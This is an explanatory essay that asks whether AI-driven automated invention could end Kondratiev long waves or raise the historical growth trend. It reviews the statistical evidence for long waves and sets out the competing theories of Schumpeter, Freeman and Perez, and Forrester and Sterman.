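# Could automated invention break the long economic wave and the historical growth trend?

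## What are the long wave and the growth trend?

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces, usually measured by output or income per person, adjusted for inflation. The growth trend is the steady average rate that growth in a rich country is said to keep to for a very long time. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) starts from the United States, where income per person has risen by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. The long wave is a proposed pattern in which world economic growth swings between faster and slower phases, with each wave lasting roughly 45 to 60 years. Far fewer economists accept that it exists. Both ideas have gained new interest now that software can do parts of scientific and engineering research. Much of growth comes from research, and nobody yet knows whether either pattern would continue if machines did most of it.

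A long wave is a proposed cycle of faster and slower growth that lasts about 45 to 60 years, much longer than the ordinary business cycle of boom and recession. It is also called the Kondratiev wave, after Nikolai Kondratiev, a Soviet economist who brought the idea to international attention in the 1920s. Two Dutch economists, Jacob van Gelderen and Salomon de Wolff, had also argued for cycles of this length. Kondratiev worked largely from prices and interest rates, and later writers turned to output, so even supporters of the theory have not always meant the same thing by a long wave.

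Many versions of the theory explain the wave by technology. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), attributes long cycles to the emergence, full use and eventual exhaustion of technologies such as electricity and the internal-combustion engine. ITIF thinks long-wave theory is perhaps the best explanation for a recent slowdown in the United States, where output per hour of work grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6 percent afterwards. The fit is loose, since the sixty years before the slowdown are long enough to contain an entire wave, including its slow phase. The choice of theory still matters, because faster growth should return if the slowdown is the low part of a wave, but there is no such reason to expect it if the trend itself has changed.

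### Growth rates and logarithmic charts

Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in income over time. Under the rule of 70, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives roughly the number of years a quantity takes to double. At 2 percent a year, income per person doubles in about 35 years and multiplies by about 19.5 over 150 years.

On an ordinary chart, steady growth looks like a curve that shoots upward at the right, even though the rate never changes. On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances stand for equal percentage changes, so the step from $5,000 to $10,000 is as tall as the step from $30,000 to $60,000. Steady growth therefore makes a straight line, and faster growth makes a steeper one. The growth trend is the slope of that line, which is the average rate at which output per person rises over many decades. Actual output per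 person fluctuates around the line, sometimes sharply, as it did in the United States during the Great Depression.

A long wave would be a slow rise and fall in output around its long-run trend, and either the wave or the trend could change without the other. Suppose output per person in a hypothetical economy grows by 2.5 percent a year for 25 years and then by 1.5 percent a year for another 25. At the end of the fast phase, it is about 13 percent higher than in an economy that started at the same level and grew at a steady 2 percent. By the end of the slow phase the lead has gone, and both economies have multiplied their output per person by 2.69. If the wave then disappears and growth settles at 2 percent, the trend is unchanged. If both phases instead speed up by one percentage point, the trend rises to 3 percent and the wave continues, with the same gap between fast and slow phases.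 Evidence that a technology had ended the slow phases would therefore not show that it had raised average growth, or the reverse.

### Level shifts and trend breaks

A level shift is a lasting rise or fall in output after which growth continues at its old rate. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate itself. On a logarithmic chart of output, a level shift moves the line up or down without changing its slope, while a trend break changes the slope.

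Suppose an economy permanently loses 25 percent of its output and then keeps growing at 2 percent a year. To return to its earlier output, it must grow by a third, which takes about 14.5 years (1.02^14.5 ≈ 1.33). The path it would have followed without the loss also rises by a third in that time, so the economy stays about 14.5 years behind that path for as long as both grow at the same rate.

Suppose instead that there is no sudden loss, but growth slows from 2 percent to 1.5 percent a year. Hardly anybody would notice in the first few years. After 150 years, output would be (1.015/1.02)^150, or about 48 percent, of what it would otherwise have been. The table shows output in both cases as a percentage of the old path.

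| Years after the change | One-off loss of 25 percent, growth still 2 percent | No sudden loss, growth down to 1.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 95 |
| 25 | 75 | 88 |
| 50 | 75 | 78 |
| 100 | 75 | 61 |
| 150 | 75 | 48 |

The slower growth rate takes almost 60 years, about the length of one long wave, to do more damage than the sudden loss. For its first 25 years, the economy in the right-hand column grows at exactly the same rate as the invented economy in its slow phase, so we could not distinguish a trend break from the low part of a wave using only 25 years of growth figures.

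New technologies can also cause upward level shifts. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. It raised productivity growth while adoption spread, but this boost to growth faded once the market was saturated. Output per hour stayed permanently higher but grew no faster than before. A program that gave every office worker a one-time 10 percent productivity gain would also cause a level shift.

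### How economists measure technology

Economists cannot observe technology directly, so they infer it from total factor productivity, the output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Say output grows by 3 percent in a year, while hours of work grow by 1 percent and the stock of machines and buildings by 3 percent. If workers receive two thirds of national income and the owners of capital one third, then under the standard method labour accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity.

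This is a rough measure of technology, and Jones, who studies growth at Stanford, lists reasons to distrust it. If capital and workers move from badly run firms to well run ones, total factor productivity rises even if nobody has invented anything. The measure can also understate invention, because American statisticians count software and research results as capital, like machine tools, and so subtract part of the contribution of new ideas before calculating the leftover. A change in measured productivity therefore does not prove that the pace of invention has changed.

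Some technologies matter far beyond the industry that makes them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called these "general-purpose technologies", and their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992) lists three characteristics of such a technology: many other industries use it, it has a lot of room for improvement, and each improvement makes research in those other industries more productive. Because of the third characteristic, a general-purpose technology can lift growth for much longer than a light bulb can. An electric motor gives a factory owner a new source of power and gives engineers a reason to design new machine tools and factory layouts around it.

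A longer-lasting boost to growth can still be temporary. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code) has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, and they infer that it will raise the level of productivity. They say that how much it adds to growth along the way depends on how quickly the economy reaches the new level, which took a long time with earlier revolutionary technologies.

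### The idea production function

To ask whether invention could speed up, economists need some account of how inventions come about. The usual one is a single equation, the idea production function, which gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the existing stock of technology:

Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and Ȧ (with a dot) is the amount by which it rises in a given period.
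- L is research effort, the effective quantity of work that goes into invention, whether people or machines do it.
- δ is a constant for the general productivity of research. A larger δ means more progress from the same effort and the same starting point.
- λ allows for duplication among researchers. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort brings only about 41 percent more, because some teams are chasing the same result.
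- β stands for diminishing returns to research: how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, Ȧ/A = δL^λA^(−β), which makes the exponent 1−β easier to interpret. If β is zero, a fixed research effort yields the same percentage growth however advanced technology is. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate from a fixed effort. The larger β is, the more quickly research gets harder as technology advances.

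The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but Jones reports that each doubling by the end of that period took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions the removal of duplicated text from the web pages on which developers train their models, an easy improvement that they can make only once.

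The same equation can describe different kinds of technology. Jones uses A for the stock of ideas behind the whole economy's output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. Algorithmic efficiency could grow rapidly with little effect on income per person if the rest of the economy hardly used the results.

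### What counts as automated invention

Automated invention means machines doing the tasks of research and development. Inventors have always used machines, so the term needs some boundaries.

Baily and colleagues class the compound microscope as an "invention of a method of invention" because it makes research more efficient, but the biologist still chooses the specimen and interprets what she sees. Automation in the strict sense begins when a machine takes over a task that a person would otherwise do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the example of AlphaFold, a program that does the demanding work of predicting the shapes of protein molecules. This is partial automation, because people still decide which proteins matter and what to do with the predictions. Under full automation, machines would do every task, including choosing what to investigate. Computers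 are already far better than people at inverting a matrix (a laborious calculation on a table of numbers), but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Helpful tools are hard to distinguish from partial automation. In his 2021 essay, Jones counts microscopes, DNA sequencing machines and the internet as automation of research already under way. Whether one agrees depends mostly on how finely one divides research into tasks. It is safer to think of automation as a rising share of tasks than as a single event.

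Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets done with a given quantity of computing hardware. A system able to do every task in a laboratory would add little research effort if there were only enough hardware to run a few copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but they point out that laboratories might still employ people because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it.

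In the idea production function, an ordinary invention raises A. People have supplied most of L, and their number grows slowly. It takes decades to raise and train a scientist, and in Jones's account population growth determines the long-run growth of research effort. Machines that do research would make L less dependent on population. Better technology would mean better research machines, which would add to L, and the larger L would raise A more quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think that most technologies arguably have some feedback into their own improvement, and a century of better laboratory equipment has not lifted American growth above its old rate (though without that equipment it might have fallen). The case for expecting more from automated invention is that it changes how an economy produces technology, and that if the automation were complete, the supply of human researchers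 would no longer limit the pace.

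## Is there good evidence that long waves exist?

Automated invention could end the long wave only if the wave exists. Most of the debate over its existence concerns the data that Kondratiev assembled. According to Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, Kondratiev was then unaware of van Gelderen's 1913 work and of the 54-year cycle that William Beveridge had reported in wheat prices.

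### Kondratiev's data and method

Kondratiev used 25 data series for England, France, the United States, Germany and the world, the longest starting around 1780. They included wholesale prices, government bond prices (a guide to interest rates), the wages of English cotton workers and farm labourers, foreign trade, bank deposits, and figures for coal, pig iron and lead. In *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, Hecht (2023) reconstructed Kondratiev's calculations.

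Kondratiev first fitted a trend to each series, using a straight line for some and a quadratic or cubic curve, which can turn once or twice, for others. He then replaced each year's deviation from the trend with the average deviation over the nine years centered on that year. Ordinary business cycles last roughly nine years, so this average mostly cancels them out. Kondratiev interpreted the slow swings that remained as long waves.

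Kondratiev dated two and a half long waves. The first rose from about 1790 to 1810–1817 and fell until 1844–1851, the second rose until 1870–1875 and fell until 1890–1896, and the third rose until 1914–1920. During the falling phases, output usually grew more slowly rather than shrinking.

Hecht found that Kondratiev took these turning points from the highs and lows of the raw figures, not directly from his method's smoothed deviations. For English prices he gave a peak in 1814 and a trough in 1849, whereas the smoothed deviations peak in 1803 and reach their low in 1830. He also listed a trough in English coal output in 1850, although his trend for that series starts in 1855. Still, when Hecht re-estimated the trend curves with modern software, the waves averaged 45 years, close to the 48 years that Kondratiev's published dates imply. Kondratiev's arithmetic was good, but it is harder to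 establish whether such calculations can distinguish a cycle from chance fluctuations.

### Few waves and false cycles

Two centuries have room for only about four waves of 50 years, and Kondratiev had two and a half. His colleague Pervushin objected at the time that this was too few either to confirm a fifty-year cycle or to refute one. Adding more series from the same period helps less than one might hope, because many of them move together. Hecht calculates a correlation of −0.93 between Kondratiev's smoothed English commodity prices and English bond prices, so those two series are close to being one piece of evidence. (In the French data the correlation is only −0.14.)

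Smoothing can also create false waves. Eugen Slutsky, who worked under Kondratiev at a research institute in Moscow, showed in 1927 that a moving average of random numbers can produce regular-looking waves. Economists call this the Slutsky–Yule effect, after Slutsky and the British statistician Udny Yule, who did related work on false correlations. The nine-year averages for 1850 and 1851 share eight of their nine yearly figures, so they cannot differ by much, and one extreme year raises or lowers nine averages in a row. The averages therefore drift in slow swings even if the yearly figures are unrelated.

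This effect alone would not produce Kondratiev's result, since nine-year averages of pure noise typically complete a swing in about 13 years. Removing the trend can make the swings much longer. When a cubic curve is fitted to any series by least squares, the deviations from it must change sign at least four times. Four changes of sign split the 135 years of Kondratiev's English price data into five stretches that average 27 years, and two such stretches make a "wave" of 54 years. A series that only wandered slowly could therefore produce waves about as long as his. But cubic trends cannot explain all of his waves, because he also found waves of about 50 years in French bond prices and English farm wages after removing only a straight line, which forces just two changes of sign.

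Hecht tried to avoid the problem with a model that estimates the trend and several cycles together, without smoothing the data first. The long cycle averaged 49 years, but it ranged from 39 years for English cast iron to 61 for French prices. The model's cycles continued with almost no outside shocks, and Hecht concluded that the economy generates long waves internally. That seems too strong a conclusion from so few waves, especially since the model has a long cycle built into it. Wartime inflation could explain all three of Kondratiev's peaks in American prices, which fall in 1814, 1866 and 1920, each at or shortly after the end of a major war.

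Earlier centuries provide more waves to study, but the results are mixed. Hecht found average cycles of 49 to 58 years in English wholesale prices from 1661 to 1790, depending on the method. In wheat prices from 1600 to 1790, he found average cycles of 32 to 39 years when he measured between turning points, but his model's direct estimate was only 16 years.

Some recent studies use wavelets, a method that separates slow and fast movements in a series while allowing the length of a cycle to change over time. Hecht reports that Gallegati and colleagues applied it in 2017 to wholesale prices in Britain, France and the United States from 1791 to 2012, and found turning points very similar to Kondratiev's. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* extends the approach to world output. Wavelets handle waves of uneven length better than older methods, but they cannot increase the number of waves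 on record.

There is good evidence that prices rose and fell in long swings before the Second World War, though their timing may not have been regular. Korotayev and Tsirel, who believe in long waves, say that the pattern then disappeared from price indices. If so, the best-documented version of the wave ended long before anyone could automate research.

### Waves in output

The case for waves in output has always been weaker. Joseph Schumpeter, who did most to popularise Kondratiev's idea, drew the long wave in *Business Cycles* (1939) as a sine curve with a period of 57 years, but he never measured how well the curve fitted any actual series. In a 1940 review, the economist Simon Kuznets complained that Schumpeter had no usable statistical procedure. According to *Cycles in basic innovations* (De Groot and Franses, 2005), Kuznets also objected in that review that Schumpeter had not shown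 that long waves existed in real economic activity as well as in prices, that major innovations came in clusters, or why they would cluster.

Kuznets's point about prices still has force. Hecht does find long cycles in English coal, iron and lead output, but those series cover only 63 to 76 years, less than two full waves. National output figures give less support for long waves. De Groot and Franses report that the economic historian Solomos Solomou looked for cycles in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. He found cycles of about 9 and 25 years in Britain, 5, 11 and 19 years in the United States, 11 and 24 years in Germany, and 5, 8 and 20 years in France. None is close to 50 years. Solomou concluded that each era has its own set of cycles and that countries do not share them. He also argued that trends themselves tend to change unpredictably, in which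 case deviations from a fixed curve are poor evidence of cycles.

In 1992, Rainer Metz reported long waves in the GDP of eight European countries. According to Korotayev and Tsirel, he later renounced the finding. Hecht cites a 2011 paper in which Metz identified long waves again, this time in British pig iron output and GDP per person.

Perhaps a wave in the world economy is too faint to see in any one country. Korotayev and Tsirel looked for it in the annual growth of world GDP from 1871 to 2007. They used spectral analysis, which compares a series with regular waves of many different lengths and measures how much of the variation each length accounts for. The main difficulty was the period from 1914 to 1946, when two world wars and the Great Depression caused far larger swings in growth than anything before or since. The authors therefore ran the analysis on four versions of the data:

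- In the original figures, a cycle of 52 to 53 years accounted for about 5 percent of the variation and was not statistically significant.
- They then replaced growth in 1914–1919 and 1939–1946 with the average rate for each of those periods. The cycle accounted for at most 8 percent of the variation and was still not significant.
- Next they replaced every year from 1914 to 1946 with that period's average growth of 1.5 percent.
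- Finally they gave the same years the average for the whole 137 years, 3.2 percent.

In the last two versions, the long wave and a shorter cycle of about 17 years together accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation. Chance alone would produce a long wave this strong 6 to 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Korotayev and Tsirel then noted that three 17-year cycles fit almost exactly into one long wave. When they treated the two cycles as parts of a single pattern, the probability fell to between 4 and 5 percent.

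The positive result depends on replacing 33 of the 137 years. This is defensible if the wars were outside disturbances that hid an underlying rhythm. Filling the gap with 1.5 percent builds a long slow phase into the data, but the wave also appears with 3.2 percent, which builds in no such phase. The significance test is less convincing, because the authors devised their own method and got below 5 percent only by adding a second cycle they had already seen in the data. With fewer than three waves in the record, small choices like these matter a lot.

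They also calculated average growth for each proposed phase, this time keeping the war years.

| Proposed phase | Years | Average growth of world GDP (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (end only) | 1871–1875 | 2.09 |
| Slow | 1876–1894 | 1.68 |
| Fast | 1895–1913 | 2.57 |
| Slow | 1914–1946 | 1.50 |
| Fast | 1947–1973 | 4.84 |
| Slow | 1974–1991 | 3.05 |
| Fast | 1992–2007 | 3.49 |

Growth alternates between fast and slow phases as the theory predicts, and does so with a second set of dates too. But seven numbers in random order would alternate this way about 5 percent of the time (272 of 5,040 possible orders). That chance would be higher if the dates were chosen after looking at the growth figures. Growth was also faster in the slow phase after 1973 than in the fast phase before 1914, so any wave is much smaller than the other changes in average growth. Some of those changes reflect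 population rather than income per person, because the figures are for total output.

Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020) argue in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* that developing countries now generate the wave in world growth, whereas rich countries did in the past. If they are right, American growth figures would be a poor place to look for the end of the wave.

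### Do major innovations cluster in depressions?

Some researchers have looked for long waves by counting inventions instead of measuring GDP. In 1975 Gerhard Mensch, a German economist, argued that basic innovations (those that create new industries) cluster near the end of a long wave's slow phase. He thought firms avoid risky new technologies while their existing products make money, and turn to them only when those profits disappear. Clark, Freeman and Soete examined the claim in 1981 and found much weaker support for it. They thought clusters could occur at any point in the wave, but most often at the start of the upswing.

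Some bunching of innovations is bound to happen by chance. Suppose innovations arrive independently of one another at an average of one a year (a Poisson process). About 37 percent of years would have none, and about 8 percent would have three or more. A few crowded years therefore don't prove that innovation comes in waves. The average rate has also risen over time, so a fair test has to allow for more innovations in later years.

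Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, used Poisson regression, which lets the expected number of innovations vary from year to year, to test whether innovations cluster. They merged two earlier lists of basic innovations, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. They then tested several definitions of clustering, from weak to strong. The working-paper version reports support only for the weakest, overdispersion, which means that the yearly counts vary more than a Poisson process would allow. Innovations may well come in bursts, but the bursts need not be evenly spaced or related to depressions. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that those who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence supports.

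De Groot and Franses took the same list, which covers 1764 to 1976, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They fitted cycles of every length from 1 to 66 years, one at a time, and kept the five that fitted best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. In a model with all five, the 61-year cycle was highly significant, while the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not significant. These results overstate the evidence for the cycles, because De Groot and Franses selected the lengths and tested them on the same data. The 213 years of data also cover only three and a half repetitions of a 61-year cycle.

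De Groot and Franses's timing results only partly support Mensch. From the 1880s onward, innovations were most frequent near the low points of the long wave, as he predicted. Before 1850, however, there were few innovations at the low points, and they peaked around 1814–1821, close to a high point in Kondratiev's wave. De Groot and Franses admit that they cannot say which pattern will hold in future. They also remark that their cycle lengths are close to the Fibonacci numbers (5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on), which probably shows how easy it is to find patterns in a series like this one.

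### Waves in technologies and institutions

Defenders of the long wave object to counting inventions by their dates. Clark, Freeman and Soete argued that a group of innovations affects the economy when it spreads, often many years after its introduction. Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez later extended this argument to institutions. They argued that a new family of technologies fits badly with existing management, politics and regulation, and that the economy enjoys 20 or 30 years of stable investment only after a difficult adjustment. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* proposes that researchers simply treat long waves as clusters of related technologies, and concedes that the subject is hard to take seriously while it remains so unclear what a long wave is.

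This reply has some merit, because railways and electricity spread over decades and forced firms to reorganise, and neither process has to produce a regular wave in GDP. But it makes the theory harder to test, because historians have a lot of freedom in deciding when the age of a technology begins and ends. Accepting it also means giving up much of the original claim, since technologies can arrive in clusters without making growth alternate between fast and slow phases.

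Some supporters remain confident that long waves exist. *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory* reports traces of them in every series it examines, using moving averages among other methods. But Silverberg argues in *When is a Wave a Wave?* that, after almost a century of discussion, there was still no scientific consensus that cycles of any particular length stand out from the general fluctuation of the economy.

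The evidence justifies fair confidence in long price swings before the Second World War, but little confidence in a regular wave in output. World GDP data fit such a wave, but they also fit a few large shocks and one exceptional postwar boom. This makes it very hard to show that anything has disrupted the pattern. Anyone who claimed that automated invention had cancelled a slow phase would first have to show that a slow phase was due. Korotayev and Tsirel, writing about the financial crisis of 2008–2009, could not decide whether it marked the start of a slow phase or a pause within a fast one. If it was a pause, they expected growth to pick up in 2011–2012 and peak in 2018–2020.

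## How could automated invention change the long wave?

If long waves in output are real, whether automated invention would change them depends on what causes them, and supporters of long-wave theory disagree about the cause. Joseph Schumpeter pointed to entrepreneurs appearing in clusters, Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez to the slow adjustment of finance and institutions to new technology, and Jay Forrester to the overbuilding of factories and machines. A shortage of inventions is not the main cause in any of these theories, so machines that invent would affect the wave mostly through their effects on imitation, borrowing and building.

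### Schumpeter's entrepreneurs

Schumpeter distinguished invention, having an idea, from innovation, putting it to commercial use. His cycle starts with an economy near equilibrium, where most firms repeat what they did the year before. A few unusually able people borrow from banks to start new kinds of business. Their success makes it easier for others to follow, who in turn make it easier for still more. The Fraser Institute's *Business Cycles* (2022) quotes Schumpeter's claim that entrepreneurs appear in clusters "exclusively" for this reason. The new firms bid up wages and the prices of materials and equipment, creating a boom. Then their products reach the market, competition reduces the pioneers' profits and some older firms fail. Growth slows until the economy settles near a new equilibrium and another cycle can begin.

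In this account, usable ideas are already plentiful. Donella Meadows, a systems scientist, described Schumpeter's waves as waves of adoption, with human creativity continuing at a fairly constant pace. A machine that only produced more inventions would add to a stock of ideas that entrepreneurs were already slow to use.

Automation could still change two later steps, pioneering and imitation. If AI could also design a product, plan its manufacture and estimate demand, going first would take less exceptional ability, and pioneers might be less bunched together in time. But the same tools would help imitators, who could copy a successful firm in months. More of them would enter, making the boom sharper and the collapse of profits quicker. We can't tell from Schumpeter's theory which effect would be larger.

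It also has trouble explaining why the cycle should last fifty years. Kuznets (1940), in *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, listed the supposed link between the distribution of entrepreneurial ability and cycles among the points that most needed criticism. Rare ability might explain why there are few pioneers at any one time, but not why decades separate one group from the next. Grinin, Devezas and Korotayev (2014) believe in long waves, but in *Kondratieff Waves* they consider Schumpeter's general theory of cycles a failure because he gave long waves the same structure as the ordinary business cycle.

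### Installation, crash and deployment

Freeman and Perez's theory explains the wave's length more easily, because institutions change slowly. In Perez's version, a technological revolution begins with two or three decades of "installation". Investors fund experiments, governments mostly don't intervene, and new industries grow while older ones decline. Speculation outruns what the new firms can earn, and financial markets crash. Political conflict follows, during which governments may or may not build institutions that suit the new technologies. If they do, "deployment" begins, and the gains spread through the whole economy.

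Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, dates the mass-production revolution from Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913, with its midpoint in the crisis of the 1930s and its full deployment in the boom of 1945 to 1971. New inventions, including nylon and synthetic rubber, kept arriving during the more than thirty years between the assembly line and the boom. But in her account, the economy lacked the arrangements that governments introduced in response to the crisis, such as the welfare state and the Bretton Woods system of international finance.

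Automated invention would act mainly on installation, by giving investors more to fund and firms more to try. It would do much less for deployment, which depends on legislation, schooling and political bargains. It could even delay deployment if each new set of technologies arrived before governments had adjusted to the last. Perez's chronology slightly supports this worry. She dates the computing revolution from the microprocessor in the early 1970s and thinks it has lasted much longer than earlier revolutions, even though inventions have been plentiful. In *A Long Delayed Golden Age* (Perez 2022), she gives six reasons for the long installation period. The two main ones are the rise of China and the separation of global finance from the productive economy.

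The loose dating that makes long-wave theory hard to test would also hide any effect of automated invention. In 2024, 53 years after the computing age began, Perez still placed the world on the threshold of that age's golden period. The entire age of mass production, from Ford's assembly line to the end of the postwar boom, lasted 58 years.

### Overbuilding of capital

Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues built a computer simulation of the American economy from the rules of thumb that managers use to order stock, hire workers and expand plants. He reported that the model produced a long wave, with peaks some 50 years apart, and that this wave brings on major depressions.

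The mechanism begins with how firms respond to a rise in demand. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a month and keeps two months' sales, 200 units, in stock. Sales rise to 110. If the owner waits two months to see whether the rise lasts, while still receiving 100 units a month, the stock falls to 180. The shop now wants 220 units in stock, so it is 40 short. To close that gap over four months, the owner must order 120 units a month. A 10 percent rise in sales has become a 20 percent rise in orders, and the shop's suppliers will amplify it again when they place their own orders. *An Integrated Theory of the Economic Long Wave* (Sterman, 1984) adds that buyers who expect shortages often order more than they want from several suppliers at once.

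The swings are largest among firms that make capital goods, such as steel, machinery and buildings, because they are furthest from the final customer. They also buy from each other. A machine-tool maker that wants to expand needs machine tools. Sterman (1985), in *A Simple Model of the Economic Long Wave*, calls this "self-ordering" and gives a simple measure of its strength. Let I be the rest of the economy's investment, P the total output of capital goods, v the amount of capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and T the average life of capital in years. In equilibrium the capital-goods industries need a capital stock of vP and must replace a fraction 1/T of it every year. Therefore:

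P = I + (v/T)P, which gives P = I / (1 − v/T)

With v at 3 and T at 20 years, the multiplier 1/(1 − 3/20) is about 1.18. An extra $100 million of yearly investment elsewhere therefore requires about $118 million of extra capital-goods production once the economy has adjusted. The effect is stronger during the adjustment, because order books are long, wages are rising, credit is easy and managers expect the growth to continue. Eventually production catches up with orders and the economy has too much capital. Investment must then stay below the normal replacement level until the excess wears out, which Sterman thinks can take a decade or more.

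What makes this theory so useful here is that its authors fed technical progress into the simulation at a uniform 1 percent a year. Population grew steadily too, at 2 percent. A wave of about 50 years appeared anyway. So a perfectly smooth supply of inventions is compatible with long waves, at least inside a model. (The result shows that overbuilding could generate a wave, not that it has done so.)

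Automated invention could change this kind of wave by making equipment obsolete sooner. If the average life of capital fell from 20 years to 10 while v stayed at 3, the multiplier would rise from 1.18 to 1.43, so each boom in orders would reinforce itself more strongly. But excess capital would also disappear faster. If firms had 20 percent too much capital and replaced only half of what wore out, they would need about seven years to get rid of the excess with a 20-year life, but less than four with a 10-year life. Together, these effects might produce shorter waves with sharper booms, although only a full simulation could show whether the wave would persist at all.

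The theory also suggests that better management could weaken the wave, because overbuilding happens when managers work with poor information and simple rules. Software that gave suppliers an accurate view of final demand, and stopped them from counting duplicate orders as real ones, would address the problem directly. This is automated management rather than automated invention, and an economy could have a lot of one without much of the other.

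### Separating the delays

All three theories contain several kinds of delay. Somebody must make the inventions, firms must build the equipment and infrastructure that embody them, the technology must spread from early users to the rest, and people must learn new skills and change their institutions. Electricity went through all of these delays. Perez points out that generators and long-distance cables depended on cheap steel, so engineers could not build a grid as soon as they understood the principle. Factories then had to replace drive belts with separately powered machines. Automated invention affects the first delay directly and the others only indirectly.

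As an example with hypothetical figures, suppose a 50-year wave consists of 10 years for invention, 15 for building capital, and 25 for diffusion and for changes in skills and institutions combined.

| Case | Invention | Building capital | Diffusion, skills and institutions | Length of wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Invention takes no time | 0 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
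| Capital also goes up twice as fast | 0 | 7.5 | 25 | 32.5 |
| Invention takes no time, but institutions need 10 more years to adjust | 0 | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Even instant invention would shorten the wave by only a fifth. Reducing the last delay from 25 years to 15 would shorten it by the same amount. The final row covers the possibility that a flood of inventions makes adjustment harder, leaving the wave as long as before.

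The arithmetic assumes that the delays come one after another. If researchers work on the next set of technologies while the current one is still spreading, their 10 years add nothing to the length of the wave, and speeding them up would not shorten it. Adding up the delays does not work at all in Forrester's theory, because the length also depends on how strongly the economy amplifies a disturbance. Sterman found that adjustments of stocks and order books alone produce swings in investment of roughly 20 years, which soon die out. The self-reinforcing effects of credit, wages and expectations stretch the swings to about 50 years and keep them going. An invention boom that made investors more excitable could therefore lengthen the wave even if it shortened every delay in the table.

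### Four possible outcomes

Perez has recently placed AI inside the existing wave, as a possible third leap in the computing revolution after the microprocessor and the internet. She argues that a technological revolution needs a group of connected innovations, usually including a cheap and widely used input and a new infrastructure, and that AI relies on the chips and networks of the existing revolution. She compares AI with the plastics of the 1930s, which spread into nearly every industry, replaced natural materials and ruined some exporting countries, but belonged to the age of mass production. On this view, AI would help develop the present wave and growth might well pick up, but the long-wave pattern would continue. *Brace for a Crash before the Golden Age of AI* reports that she emphasizes how volatile investors' mood can be.

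Perez thinks AI could also be a forerunner of a sixth revolution, in which it would combine with biotechnology and new materials, much as steel and electricity each appeared during one revolution and became central to a later one. Leo and Simone Nefiodow, who expect health and biotechnology to lead the sixth wave, believed by 2014 that it was in its early stages, while Leonid and Anton Grinin expected it only in the 2020s. These arguments rely on historical analogy and use almost no growth data. AI could spread as plastics did and still differ from them in being able to do research, which Perez's comparison does not address.

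A second possibility is that waves continue but get shorter. Daniel Šmihula, a Slovak scholar, argues that technical progress shortens them. In his theory, a boom follows each technological revolution as firms put the new technologies to use. The boom ends when markets fill up and profits fall to the level of those in older industries. The stagnation that follows makes people willing to take risks again. He dates the starts of modern revolutions to 1600, 1780, 1880, 1940 and 1985, with a hypothetical one around 2015. The gaps between them are 180, 100, 60, 45 and 30 years.

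Šmihula's dates are his own judgements about when the most important innovations came together, although automated invention would seem to fit his sequence well. Perez, looking at much the same history, starts her revolutions in the 1770s, 1830s, 1870s, 1910s and 1970s. The gaps between them are roughly 60, 40, 40 and 60 years, so they do not steadily shorten. Šmihula's pattern also could not continue for long. If each gap were two thirds of the one before, the gaps after 2015 would be 20 years, 13 years, 9 years and so on, and infinitely many revolutions would occur before 2075.

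The third outcome is steadier growth, without the slow phase. The argument for it starts from a feedback loop in which firms invest in technical skills and create new products, the products open new markets, and the income from those markets pays for more skills. If AI speeds up this loop, a new market can start growing before the old one declines. One model of the process has an equation that relates spending on skills to the later size of the market. The equation allows for saturation, so each further unit of spending expands the market by less as the market gets bigger.

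Growth saturates in the model too: in a sample run, both spending and the market grow quickly and then level off. Growth resumes only if managers notice the limit early and launch a different line of technology in time. This foresight is an assumption of the model, and without it the slow phase returns. The accompanying data cover ordinary business cycles, which last a few years. Over more than 160 years, the average American expansion has become 2.4 times as long and the average recession 1.9 times shorter, but milder recessions are compatible with decades of slow growth. The argument also favours gradual automation, on the grounds that rapid automation would raise unemployment and the risk of a crisis. It therefore gives little support to the idea that a sudden burst of machine invention would calm the economy.

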